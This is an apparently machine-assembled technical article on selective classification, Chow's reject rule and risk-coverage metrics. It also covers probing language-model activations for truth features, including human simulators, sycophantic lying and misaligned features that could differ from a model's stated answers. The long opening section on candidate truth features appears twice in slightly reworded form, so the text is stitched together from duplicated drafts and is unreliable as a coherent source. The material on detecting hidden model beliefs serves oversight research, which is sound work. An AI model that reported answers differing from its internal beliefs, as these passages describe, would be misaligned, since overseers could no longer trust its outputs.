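# Selective classification and learning to defer as models for deferral to humans

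## Abstaining, deferring and candidate truth features

Selective classification is the study of predictors that may abstain from answering. In learning to defer, the predictor may pass a question to a human expert, who is sometimes wrong. In both, a function called the rejector determines whether the system answers each question. The rejector usually uses a confidence score, a number that should rise with the chance that an answer is correct. When the score falls below a threshold, the system abstains or defers.

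Sometimes the warning sign has a different shape. Suppose an engineer puts yes/no questions to a language model and, not trusting the words it prints, reads the answers from its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. She finds three quantities in there that each behave like "this statement is true". On most questions they agree. On some, one of them gives "yes" and the other two give "no", and nothing marks any of the three as the real one. Each is a candidate truth feature: a quantity read from the activations that behaves like a true/false judgement and that nobody has ruled out as the model's real belief. ("Belief" is shorthand. Philosophers still dispute whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.)

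### Where the candidates come from

A model trained to imitate human text may repeat human errors, and one trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for the answer in the model's internal activations, without using its output or learning from correct answers.

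Their method, contrast-consistent search, works on pairs of texts. The question "Are cats mammals?" yields one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and exactly one of the two is true. The researchers run both through the model and record the activations. From every "Yes" text they subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts, and likewise for "No", so that the difference in the last word mostly drops out. A probe (a weighted sum of the activations, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1) then gives each text a probability of being true: p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small, averaged over all the pairs:

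[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that returns 0.5 for everything would meet this condition, so the right-hand term penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

Across ten question sets, and averaged over five models, the probes reached 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with the answers calibrated, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. The result for one model, UnifiedQA, is more telling. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real question, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy did not fall. Most of the other models resisted the misleading text, so this is only one case in which a model's output differed from what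 a probe could read from it.

The training objective doesn't determine which end of the probe means "yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe in both directions and kept the better score, which uses one bit of information from the correct answers. They also sketch a way to choose the direction without labels. Anyone using disagreement as a signal has to fix the direction first, because a feature and its mirror image disagree on every question.

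### How many candidates there are

Collin Burns, the paper's first author, did not claim that the search would find the model's belief. He expected a more capable future model to have several features that pass this sort of test, representing what the model itself believes, what a human would say is true, and perhaps what a misaligned AI system would say. But he conjectured that there would be only a few, since a model gains little from computing, for every question, whether one particular celebrity would agree. He guessed that choosing among them would take one to three bits of information, meaning two to eight candidates, and he doubted that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would make much difference.

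The second candidate truth feature on Burns's list is a human simulator, which tracks what a human would say is true rather than what is true. Burns thought it could be identified using questions beyond human knowledge, where it should assign probabilities near 50% while the model's own belief remains strong. That works if people recognize the limits of their knowledge. Where they are confidently wrong, the human simulator would also assign a high probability to the wrong answer.

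The consistency test turned out to be very weak. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of questions passes it. For example, let h be 1 for questions that mention a river and 0 for the rest, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The left-hand term of the loss becomes [h − h]², which is zero, and the smaller of h and 1 − h is also always zero. The probe therefore achieves a perfect loss by detecting rivers. The proof does not show that training would ever find such a probe, or that a weighted sum of activations could express it, so the rest of the argument depends on the experiments.

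In those experiments, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to questions about whether a film review was positive. After they appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each review, the probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. When the text included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. In a subtler version, closer to the engineer's situation, the task was to name the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed an Alice who answers correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search then gave Alice's wrong answer on companies and did well on everything else. The other probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not reproduce her error. One method on one model therefore produced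 candidates that largely agreed except on companies. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not track a character's beliefs at all, and that in the film reviews they could simply register whether two words in the text match.

They also answer Burns's conjecture. Features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people are useful for predicting text from the internet, and such beliefs are about as consistent under negation as knowledge is. If that is right, there could easily be hundreds of these features rather than "a few".

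Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tried to count the candidate truth features. He ran the search for twenty rounds, each time excluding the directions already found, and accuracy fell only slightly. Since combinations of these directions often work too, he estimated that at least 20 bits of information are missing, enough to choose among about a million candidates. Even probes with random, untrained weights scored high. I would not read the million too literally, because many of these candidates must be near-copies of each other. Two candidates can differ on a yes/no question only if one of them is wrong, so the probes from Roger's first two rounds on UnifiedQA, which were 92% and 91% accurate, can differ on at most 17% of the questions. The dangerous candidates are those that agree on questions with known answers but differ on questions nobody can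 check.

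## Abstaining, deferring and candidate truth features

Selective classification is the study of predictors that may decline to answer. In the related setting of learning to defer, the predictor may pass a question to a human expert, who is sometimes wrong. In both, a function called the rejector determines whether the system answers each question. The rejector usually relies on a confidence score, a number that should rise with the chance that an answer is correct. When the score falls below a threshold, the system abstains or defers.

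Sometimes the warning sign has a different shape. Suppose an engineer puts yes/no questions to a language model and, not trusting the words it prints, reads the answers from its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. She finds three quantities in there that each behave like "this statement is true". On most questions they agree. On some, one of them gives "yes" and the other two give "no", and nothing marks any of the three as the real one. Each is a candidate truth feature: a quantity read from the activations that behaves like a true/false judgement and that nobody has ruled out as the model's real belief. ("Belief" is shorthand. Philosophers still dispute whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.)

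### Where the candidates come from

A model trained to imitate human text may repeat human errors, and one trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for the answer in the model's internal activations, without using its output or any labelled answers.

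Their method, contrast-consistent search, works on pairs of texts. The question "Are cats mammals?" yields one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and exactly one of the two is true. The researchers run both through the model and record the activations. From every "Yes" text they subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts, and likewise for "No", so that the difference in the last word mostly drops out. A probe (a weighted sum of the activations, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1) then gives each text a probability of being true: p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small, averaged over all the pairs:

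[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that returns 0.5 for everything also meets this condition, so the right-hand term penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten question sets. Asking the models directly, with the answers calibrated, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. More tellingly, when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one in the prompt for a model called UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy did not fall. Most of the other models resisted the misleading text, so this is only one case of a probe staying accurate while a model's answers got worse.

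The training objective doesn't determine which end of the probe means "yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe in both directions and kept the better score, which uses one bit of information from the correct answers. They also sketch a way to choose the direction without labels. The choice matters to anyone watching for disagreement, because a feature and its negation disagree on every question. The engineer therefore has to fix the direction before disagreement can mean anything.

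### How many candidates there are

Collin Burns, the paper's first author, expected a more capable future model to have several features that pass this kind of test: what the model itself takes to be true, what a human would say is true, and perhaps what a misaligned AI system would say. He did not claim that the search would find the first of these. He conjectured that there would be only a few such features, because a model gains little from working out, for every question, whether a particular celebrity would agree. He guessed that choosing among them would take one to three more bits of information (two to eight candidates), and he doubted that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would make much difference.

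A human simulator is a candidate truth feature that tracks what a human would say is true rather than what is true. Burns thought it could be identified by asking questions beyond human knowledge, where it should stay near 50/50 while the model's own belief stays confident. This works if people recognize what they don't know, but where they are confidently wrong, a feature that tracks their answers would be confident too.

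The consistency test is very weak. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of questions passes it. For example, let h be 1 for questions that mention a river and 0 for the rest, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The left-hand term becomes [h − h]², which is zero, and the smaller of h and 1 − h is always zero too. The loss is therefore zero, its minimum, although the probe only detects whether a question mentions a river. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a weighted sum of activations could express it, so the rest of the argument depends on the experiments.

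In those experiments, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to questions about whether a film review was positive. When they appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each review, the probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. When the text included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. In a subtler version, closer to the engineer's situation, the task was to name the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed an Alice who answers correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search then gave Alice's wrong answer on companies and did well on everything else. The remaining probes differed from these only in their random starting weights, so one method on one model produced candidates that largely agreed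 except on companies. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not track a character's beliefs at all, and that in the film reviews they could simply register whether two words in the text match.

They also respond directly to Burns's conjecture. Features that represent superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people are useful for predicting text from the internet, and these beliefs satisfy the consistency test as naturally as knowledge does. If that is right, there could easily be hundreds of features that pass the test, rather than "a few".

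Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, estimated how many candidates there are. He ran the search for twenty rounds, each time excluding the directions already found, and accuracy fell only slightly. Because combinations of these directions often work too, he estimated that singling out the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, which corresponds to about a million candidates. Even probes with random, untrained weights scored high. But there are fewer distinct candidates than this, because many must be near-copies of each other. Two candidates can only differ on a yes/no question if one of them is wrong, so the probes from Roger's first two rounds on UnifiedQA, with accuracies of 92% and 91%, can differ on at most 17% of the questions. The dangerous candidates are those that agree on questions with known answers but disagree on questions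 nobody can check.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has added evidence to the dispute but not settled it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found several mutually orthogonal directions that separate true from false across many kinds of statement, and others that work for only one kind. Probes trained on ordinary facts were close to useless on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to suit the user. The layer a probe reads from also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that a probe for simple statements about cities, read from early layers, ranks the negated statements almost exactly backwards. Label-free methods still tend to find whatever stands out most. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues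 (2026) sought the factual correctness of political claims, but nearly every method returned something closer to the claims' political leaning, and pooling many probes helped only in part. A newer search method from Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did no better than guessing when the "right" answer was a personal preference for poems that mention the sun. The evidence most favourable to Burns comes from role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned a model to speak as various historical figures. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, falsehoods that the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05. Role-play therefore seems to leave the probed feature mostly unchanged, although the model could still represent the figure's beliefs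 in a separate feature.

### Choosing, abstaining and deferring

The engineer has three candidates, A, B and C. A flagged question is one on which they do not all give the same answer, and the disagreement pattern shows which candidates agree with each other.

| Question | A | B | C | Disagreement pattern | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | none | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | A against B and C | no |
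| 3 | no | no | yes | C against A and B | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | A against B and C | yes |

The default answer is the one the system gives if it neither abstains nor defers. Using the majority answer as the default here is only a convention. If B and C are near-copies of one human simulator, the majority on questions 2 and 4 is a single answer counted twice.

One option is to treat a single candidate, say A, as the model's belief and ignore the others. The system then answers every question, including those no human could settle. The clearest information for choosing a candidate comes from trusted labels, which are answers that someone independently knows to be correct. If the model's belief is right on question 2, a trusted label for that question eliminates either A or both B and C. But people mostly have trusted labels for questions that people can answer, and a human simulator also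 does well on those. A wrong choice also removes disagreement between candidates as a warning sign, because only one candidate remains.

A system that abstains gives no answer and incurs a fixed penalty, called the reject cost, while an error carries a penalty of 1. The reject cost is fixed because there is no answer to compare with the truth and because it does not depend on who handles the question next. Under Chow's rule, the classical result on abstention, the system abstains when its chance of error exceeds the reject cost.

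In deferral, the system passes the question to a human and returns the human's answer. The expected loss from deferring is therefore the human's error rate on that type of question, plus the cost of the person's time. Suppose abstaining carries a penalty of 0.2, and the default answer has a 40% chance of being wrong on each of two flagged questions. Abstaining then beats the default on both. If the human errs 5% of the time on questions like the first, about local geography, and 50% of the time on questions like the second, an open problem in chemistry, then deferring is the best option for the geography question and the worst for the chemistry question, leaving aside the cost of time. A single fixed penalty for deferring would hide that difference. Human simulators complicate the comparison further, because such a candidate already predicts the human's answer.

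With a confidence score, the rejector needs only a threshold. Disagreement patterns have no natural order to which a threshold could apply. Three candidates can split into two sides in three ways, eight can do so in 127, and "A against B and C" is neither more nor less confident than "C against A and B". Counting votes would order the patterns but discard which candidate stood alone, and that information may be what separates a human misconception from a fault in one probe. A system that uses disagreement therefore needs a rule for which patterns lead it to give the default answer, abstain or defer to a human, and it needs a source for the error rates behind that rule.

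## Chow's rule for declining to answer

Chow's rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Worn print and noise in the device make some characters hard to identify, so a machine that has to name every character will misread some. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading as a problem in statistical decision theory, which assigns a loss to the consequences of each decision and finds the policy with the lowest expected loss. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. In this literature, "reject" means "abstain".

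### From costs to a threshold

Let d be the reject cost, with an error still costing 1 and a correct answer 0. For a question x, write p(x) for the probability of the most probable answer, given everything the system can observe about x. If the system gives that answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), so its expected cost is 1 − p(x). No other answer is more likely to be right, so none has a lower expected cost. The system therefore only has to compare 1 − p(x) with d. Answering costs no more than abstaining when 1 − p(x) ≤ d, which gives the rule:

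answer with the most probable class if p(x) ≥ 1 − d, otherwise reject

The decision on one question doesn't change the losses on any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss each time gives the lowest average loss of any rule that uses the same information.

Real costs are rarely 0, 1 and d, but they can be rescaled to that form. If an error costs w_e, a correct answer w_c and a rejection w_r, the threshold depends on the ratio (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c), as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets out. This ratio replaces d. For example, if a wrong answer loses £50, a correct one earns £10 and a rejection loses £2, then d = (2 + 10)/(50 + 10) = 0.2, and the system should answer when it is at least 80% sure.

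In a yes/no problem the two probabilities add up to 1, so the more probable answer has at most a 1/2 chance of being wrong. If d exceeds 1/2, even a coin toss has a lower expected loss than rejection, so the system always answers. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, therefore give Chow's rule for two classes with a threshold of at least 1/2. With ten possible answers, the most probable one may have a probability as low as 0.1, so rejection can be the better choice at any d below 0.9.

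For smaller d, the binary rule divides the probability of "yes" into three ranges. With d = 0.2, the system answers "yes" above 0.8, answers "no" below 0.2 and rejects in between. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the rule requires only the range, not the exact probability. The system answers "yes" whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

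The limit of 1/2 holds only if the system gives the most probable answer, which a default answer chosen by majority vote may not be. Suppose B and C copy a human misconception and their shared answer has a 70% chance of being wrong. Abstaining is then better than giving the majority answer even at d = 0.6, but switching to A's answer, which has a 30% chance of being wrong, would be better than either.

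### A thousand questions

In this example, a system faces 1,000 questions in four groups of 250. Within a group, the system's best answer has the same probability of being correct for every question. The reject cost is 0.2.

| Questions | Probability correct | Expected errors if answered | Cost if rejected | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.95 | 12.5 | 50 | answer |
| 250 | 0.85 | 37.5 | 50 | answer |
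| 250 | 0.70 | 75 | 50 | reject |
| 250 | 0.55 | 112.5 | 50 | reject |

A system that answers every question makes 237.5 errors on average, a loss of 0.2375 per question. Under Chow's rule, it answers only the first two groups, where it makes 50 errors on average, and rejecting the other 500 questions adds a loss of 100. The total loss is 150, or 0.15 per question. Coverage falls from 100% to 50%, and selective risk falls from 23.75% to 10%.

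The system would have answered an average of 312.5 of the 500 rejected questions correctly, so the rule loses many correct answers. It also does not spread its rejections evenly over topics. If the group at 0.55 contained all the chemistry questions, the system would never answer one.

The selective risk of 10% is also well below the reject cost of 20%. The reject cost, d, is the highest chance of error allowed on any answered question. Selective risk is the average over all answered questions, and most of them have a chance of error below that limit. If the probabilities are correct, selective risk can never exceed d.

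### How the reject curve determines the error curve

As d falls from 0.5 towards zero, the system becomes stricter and stops answering each group once d drops below that group's chance of error.

| Reject cost d | Share rejected | Errors as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.45 | 0 | 0.2375 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.1250 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.0500 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.0125 |
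| below 0.05 | 1 | 0 |

When d passes 0.45, the system rejects another quarter of the questions, and the error rate falls by 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125. At 0.30 it falls by 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. The same holds when the probabilities vary continuously. Tighten the threshold slightly, from t to just below t, and the newly rejected questions are those with an error chance of almost exactly t. The error rate E therefore falls by t times the increase in the rejection rate R:

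dE = −t dR

Adding up these small changes from 0 to t gives Chow's relation:

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ t′ dR(t′)

The rejection rate at every threshold up to t thus determines the error rate at t. The relation also implies that rejections have diminishing returns. In the example, the first 250 rejections prevent 112.5 errors and the last 250 prevent only 12.5.

The lowest achievable average cost is also the area under the reject curve between 0 and d. For the four groups with d = 0.2, that area is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.15, the same figure as before. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) applies this to telling two quantum states apart when the measurement may be inconclusive. For one pair of states and a reject cost of 0.3, the best strategy rejects 72.4% of the time and errs 4.28% of the time. Its expected cost is therefore 0.0428 + 0.3 × 0.724, or about 0.26, which matches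 the area under the reject curve up to 0.3.

An engineer can measure the rejection rate without knowing the correct answers, by counting the questions that fall below each threshold. If her system's probabilities are correct, she can therefore work out its error rate from unlabelled questions. If she also has some trusted labels, she can compare the predicted error rate with the real one, and a clear gap between them means that the probabilities are wrong. A match is weaker evidence that they are right, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others.

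### Three problems, one form of rule

Sometimes nobody can name a reject cost. A hospital may have no idea how many hours of a doctor's time are worth one missed diagnosis, yet it may know what error rate it can tolerate or how many cases its staff can review. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare three versions of the problem:

| Version | Fixed in advance | Goal |
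|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | reject cost | lowest expected cost |
| Bounded-improvement | maximum selective risk | highest coverage |
| Bounded-coverage | minimum coverage | lowest selective risk |

Franc and colleagues knew of no earlier formal definition of the bounded-coverage version, though Chow's 1957 paper already mentions much the same problem, minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate.

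They proved that one form of rule solves all three. Let r(x) be the conditional error, meaning the chance that the system's answer to x is wrong given what it observes. (If the system gives the most probable answer, r(x) = 1 − p(x).) The rule has a threshold α and a probability ν:

- if r(x) < α, answer
- if r(x) > α, reject
- if r(x) = α, answer with probability ν

The system should start with the questions it is least likely to get wrong and continue in order of increasing risk. The three versions of the problem differ only in where it stops. Suppose a system instead answers 50 questions that each have a 30% chance of error and rejects 50 that each have a 15% chance. Swapping the two groups would keep coverage the same and reduce the expected number of errors among the answered questions from 15 to 7.5, so a rule that allows such a swap is not optimal in any of the three versions. The result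 also holds for a fixed classifier that doesn't always give the most probable answer, such as a majority vote.

In the example, a reject cost of 0.2 makes the system stop after the group at 0.85. Suppose the engineer instead caps selective risk at 15%. The two safest groups together have a selective risk of 10%, so the system can also answer some of the questions at 0.70. Answering two thirds of that group (about 167 questions) brings selective risk to exactly 15% and coverage to about 67%. The threshold α is then 0.30, twice the cap, because it applies to the riskiest question the system answers, while the cap applies to the average over all answered questions. If she asks for 60% coverage instead, the system answers 100 of the 250 questions at 0.70, so ν = 0.4 and selective risk is 13.3%.

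These last two cases are the reason for the random choice. It is unnecessary with a fixed reject cost, because answering and rejecting have the same expected cost at the boundary, and when r(x) varies continuously, because hardly any questions then lie exactly at the threshold. But a signal with few distinct values can put a whole block of questions there. If the system must answer either all or none of the block at 0.70, it has to stop at 50% coverage to stay within the 15% cap, and it has to go to 75% to reach the 60% target. The disagreement pattern of three candidates has the same problem, since it takes only four values, counting unanimity. Randomizing solves the problem on average, but it means treating two questions differently when the evidence about them is the same.

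### Only the order matters

The rule uses r(x) to put questions in order and then cuts the order at one point. Any score that gives the same order will do. Franc and colleagues call a function s a proper uncertainty score if, for every pair of questions x and x′,

r(x) < r(x′) implies s(x) < s(x′)

For the four groups, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 work as well as the error chances 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, once the engineer adjusts the threshold to match. The definition allows questions with equal error chances to have different scores, but not questions with different error chances to have the same score. For example, a score that gave the same value to the groups with error chances 0.15 and 0.30 would be improper, because no threshold could then separate them.

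Ranking questions by score does not determine where to set the cutoff. To apply a reject cost of 0.2, the engineer has to know the score at which the chance of error passes 20%. To enforce a cap on selective risk, she has to know how often the answered questions are wrong. Both require labelled examples or trustworthy probabilities. A coverage target is easier to meet, because she can rank unlabelled questions by score and set the cutoff to answer the share she wants.

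Franc and colleagues propose two ways to learn a proper score for an existing classifier. The simpler one is regression. A second model learns to predict the classifier's loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is r(x) itself. The other method learns only how to order examples by uncertainty. For every wrong answer, it counts the examples whose uncertainty scores are at least as high, then adds up the counts. The total is small when the wrong answers have the highest scores, and a smooth version of it is easy to minimize. Both methods recover a proper score if the data are unlimited and the score can take any form. The engineer can later change the threshold without retraining the classifier or the score, and each threshold gives one point on a risk–coverage curve.

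### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal when it uses the true probabilities, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* notes that these cannot be known exactly in practice. Charoenphakdee and colleagues add that estimates of them are unreliable both when a model has the wrong form and when it is very flexible, as deep neural networks are.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) links the optimal rule to the gap between estimated and true probabilities. Its version uses cross-entropy, a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct answer. The expected loss on a question then has two parts:

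expected loss = H(η\*) + KL(η\* ‖ η)

Here η\* are the true probabilities and η the estimated ones. H(η\*) is the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect estimates, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimates are from the truth. The system should reject when the sum exceeds the reject cost. It should therefore reject even an easy question if its estimate is far enough off, and the size of error it can tolerate varies from question to question. Computing either term requires the true probabilities, so the formula explains why the decision is difficult but does not make it easier.

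Some errors in the reported probabilities can be corrected, once someone notices them, by changing the threshold. Suppose the system is overconfident and reports 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.84 for the four groups, whose real probabilities are still 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. With d = 0.2 it answers everything, because every reported figure is above 0.8, and the average cost goes back up to 0.2375. But the reported figures still rank the groups correctly, so a threshold of 0.93 restores the optimal decisions. An engineer could use labelled examples to find this threshold.

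Errors in the estimated probabilities do more harm when they change the order in which items rank by confidence. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, illustrate this with two classes whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. In the overlap, the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other. A single threshold then accepts some items of the first class that it should reject, and rejects some of the second that it should accept. Raising the threshold corrects the first mistake but makes the second worse.

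To illustrate the harm from inaccurate probability estimates, suppose the system gives 100 "yes" answers, each with an estimated 0.85 probability of being correct but a true probability of 0.75. It also gives 100 "no" answers, each with an estimated probability of 0.75 but a true probability of 0.85. The reject cost is 0.2.

| Policy | Cost of the "yes" group | Cost of the "no" group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
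| Single threshold at 0.8 | 25 (answered) | 20 (rejected) | 45 |
| Answer everything | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Reject everything | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Threshold 0.9 for "yes", 0.7 for "no" | 20 (rejected) | 15 (answered) | 35 |

The threshold that Chow's formula prescribes does worst here, and no other single threshold gets below 40. The last row shows the remedy of Fumera and colleagues, which uses a separate threshold for each predicted class. They start with no items rejected and raise the thresholds in small steps, each time choosing the change that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection, until they reach a maximum rejection rate. This search may miss the best combination of thresholds.

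Fumera and colleagues tested class-specific thresholds on remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, where a classifier had to assign each pixel to one of five classes, such as potatoes, carrots or bare soil. They trained two classifiers, a small neural network and one that compares each pixel with its 21 nearest neighbours, on 5,124 pixels and tested them on 5,820. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%, and the neural network's results were similar. But they chose the thresholds on the test pixels themselves. A single threshold is the special case in which all the class thresholds are equal, so the best set of class thresholds can never do worse than a single threshold on the data used to choose it. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of the gain on new images.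 The theoretical argument, whose full proof they give in a separate report, doesn't depend on this experiment.

Class-specific thresholds can correct mistakes that depend on the predicted class, but they can't change how cases are ranked within a class. For example, a human simulator might give "yes" a probability of 0.97 for both a familiar fact and a popular misconception. Any threshold then accepts both or rejects both, so separating them requires other information, such as a second candidate's answer.

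Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating probabilities by turning Chow's rule into a rule about disagreement between two yes/no classifiers, which they train with unequal penalties. For d = 0.2, the first has a penalty of 0.8 for a false "yes" and 0.2 for a false "no", so it should answer "yes" only when the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. The second has the penalties reversed, so it should answer "yes" whenever the probability exceeds 0.2. If both give the same answer, the system uses it. If they disagree, the probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the system rejects. This range is known only because the penalties fix the two cut-offs. The engineer's candidates A, B and C weren't trained with such penalties, so a disagreement among them doesn't place the probability in any known range.

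## Measuring and guaranteeing the trade between coverage and risk

An engineer who has no reliable probabilities can still count how often a system answers and how often its answers are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as a pair (f, g), called a selective classifier. The predictor f has an answer for every question x. The selection function g, which is the rejector written as a number, equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. Let the loss ℓ be 1 when f(x) differs from the correct answer y and 0 when it matches, and let E stand for the average over all questions. Then:

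coverage: φ = E[g(x)]

selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

The numerator of R is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. Dividing it by coverage gives the share of answered questions that the system gets wrong.

### The risk–coverage curve

Each threshold on the confidence score gives one coverage and one selective risk, and these pairs form the risk–coverage curve. In the Chow's rule example with four groups of questions, selective risk stays at 5% until the system has answered the whole first group, at 25% coverage. It then rises to 10% at 50% coverage, 16.7% at 75% and 23.75% at 100%.

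An uninformative score would give a flat line at 23.75%. A perfect score would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. Since the system is right on 76.25% of the questions, its selective risk would then stay at zero up to 76.25% coverage and rise after that. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between the real curve and the perfect one the selective-classification gap. In the example, the gap is 16.7 percentage points at 75% coverage.

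A good score can still leave a large gap. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms: noise in the correct answers, the limits of the predictor, ranking errors, sampling error, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. In the four-group example, the ranking term is zero because the score already orders the questions by their true chance of a correct answer. The whole gap arises because the perfect curve is drawn as if the system could distinguish the questions within a group, which it can't do.

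Where ranking errors do contribute, recalibrating the score rarely helps, because most calibration methods change the scores but not their order, and the curve depends only on the order. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that improvement requires scores that rank the questions differently, for example from richer features or a combination of several models. No method for producing such scores works everywhere. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found that none was clearly best and that most of the differences were not statistically significant.

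### What the area under the curve hides

Researchers who compare many methods usually want one number for each. The most common is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. With N test questions in order of confidence, and R₍ᵢ₎ as the selective risk when the system answers only the i most confident ones,

AURC = (R₍₁₎ + R₍₂₎ + … + R₍ₙ₎) / N, with n = N

The area for the four groups is about 0.118, compared with 0.2375 for an uninformative score and 0.031 for a perfect one. Franc and colleagues interpret the area as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random, but nobody runs a system that way. A clinic that must handle 90% of its cases automatically gains nothing from a low risk at 20% coverage, yet that part of the curve counts as much as any other.

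The area also depends on the predictor's accuracy. An area of 0.118 is decent for a system that errs on 24% of all questions, but no better than random ordering for one that errs on 12%. One correction, excess AURC, subtracts the area that perfect ordering would give, which leaves 0.088 in the example. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a normalized version that runs from 0 for perfect ordering to 1 for random ordering, on which the four-group system would score about 0.42.

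Neither correction changes how much each error counts. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewrites the area as a sum of errors, each weighted only by its place in the confidence ranking. With 1,000 questions, an error on the most confident answer has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. An error in 500th place has a weight of 0.69, and one in last place 0.001. Moving an error from first to second place therefore improves the area 500 times as much as moving one from 500th to 501st.

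*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) compares two methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method had both higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking, but the other scored better on the area under the risk-coverage curve. A few confident errors near the top of the ranking outweighed everything else in that score, and the photographs involved turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

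Their replacement drops the division by coverage. It averages the errors as a share of all questions, which is the error rate E from Chow's relation, over every level of coverage. If a is the accuracy at full coverage and A is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, the new measure, AUGRC, equals

(1 − A) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

It improves whenever a or A improves, whereas AURC does not always do so. For the four groups, a is 0.7625 and A is 0.733, so the result is about 0.077. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to this measure changed the top three on five of the datasets.

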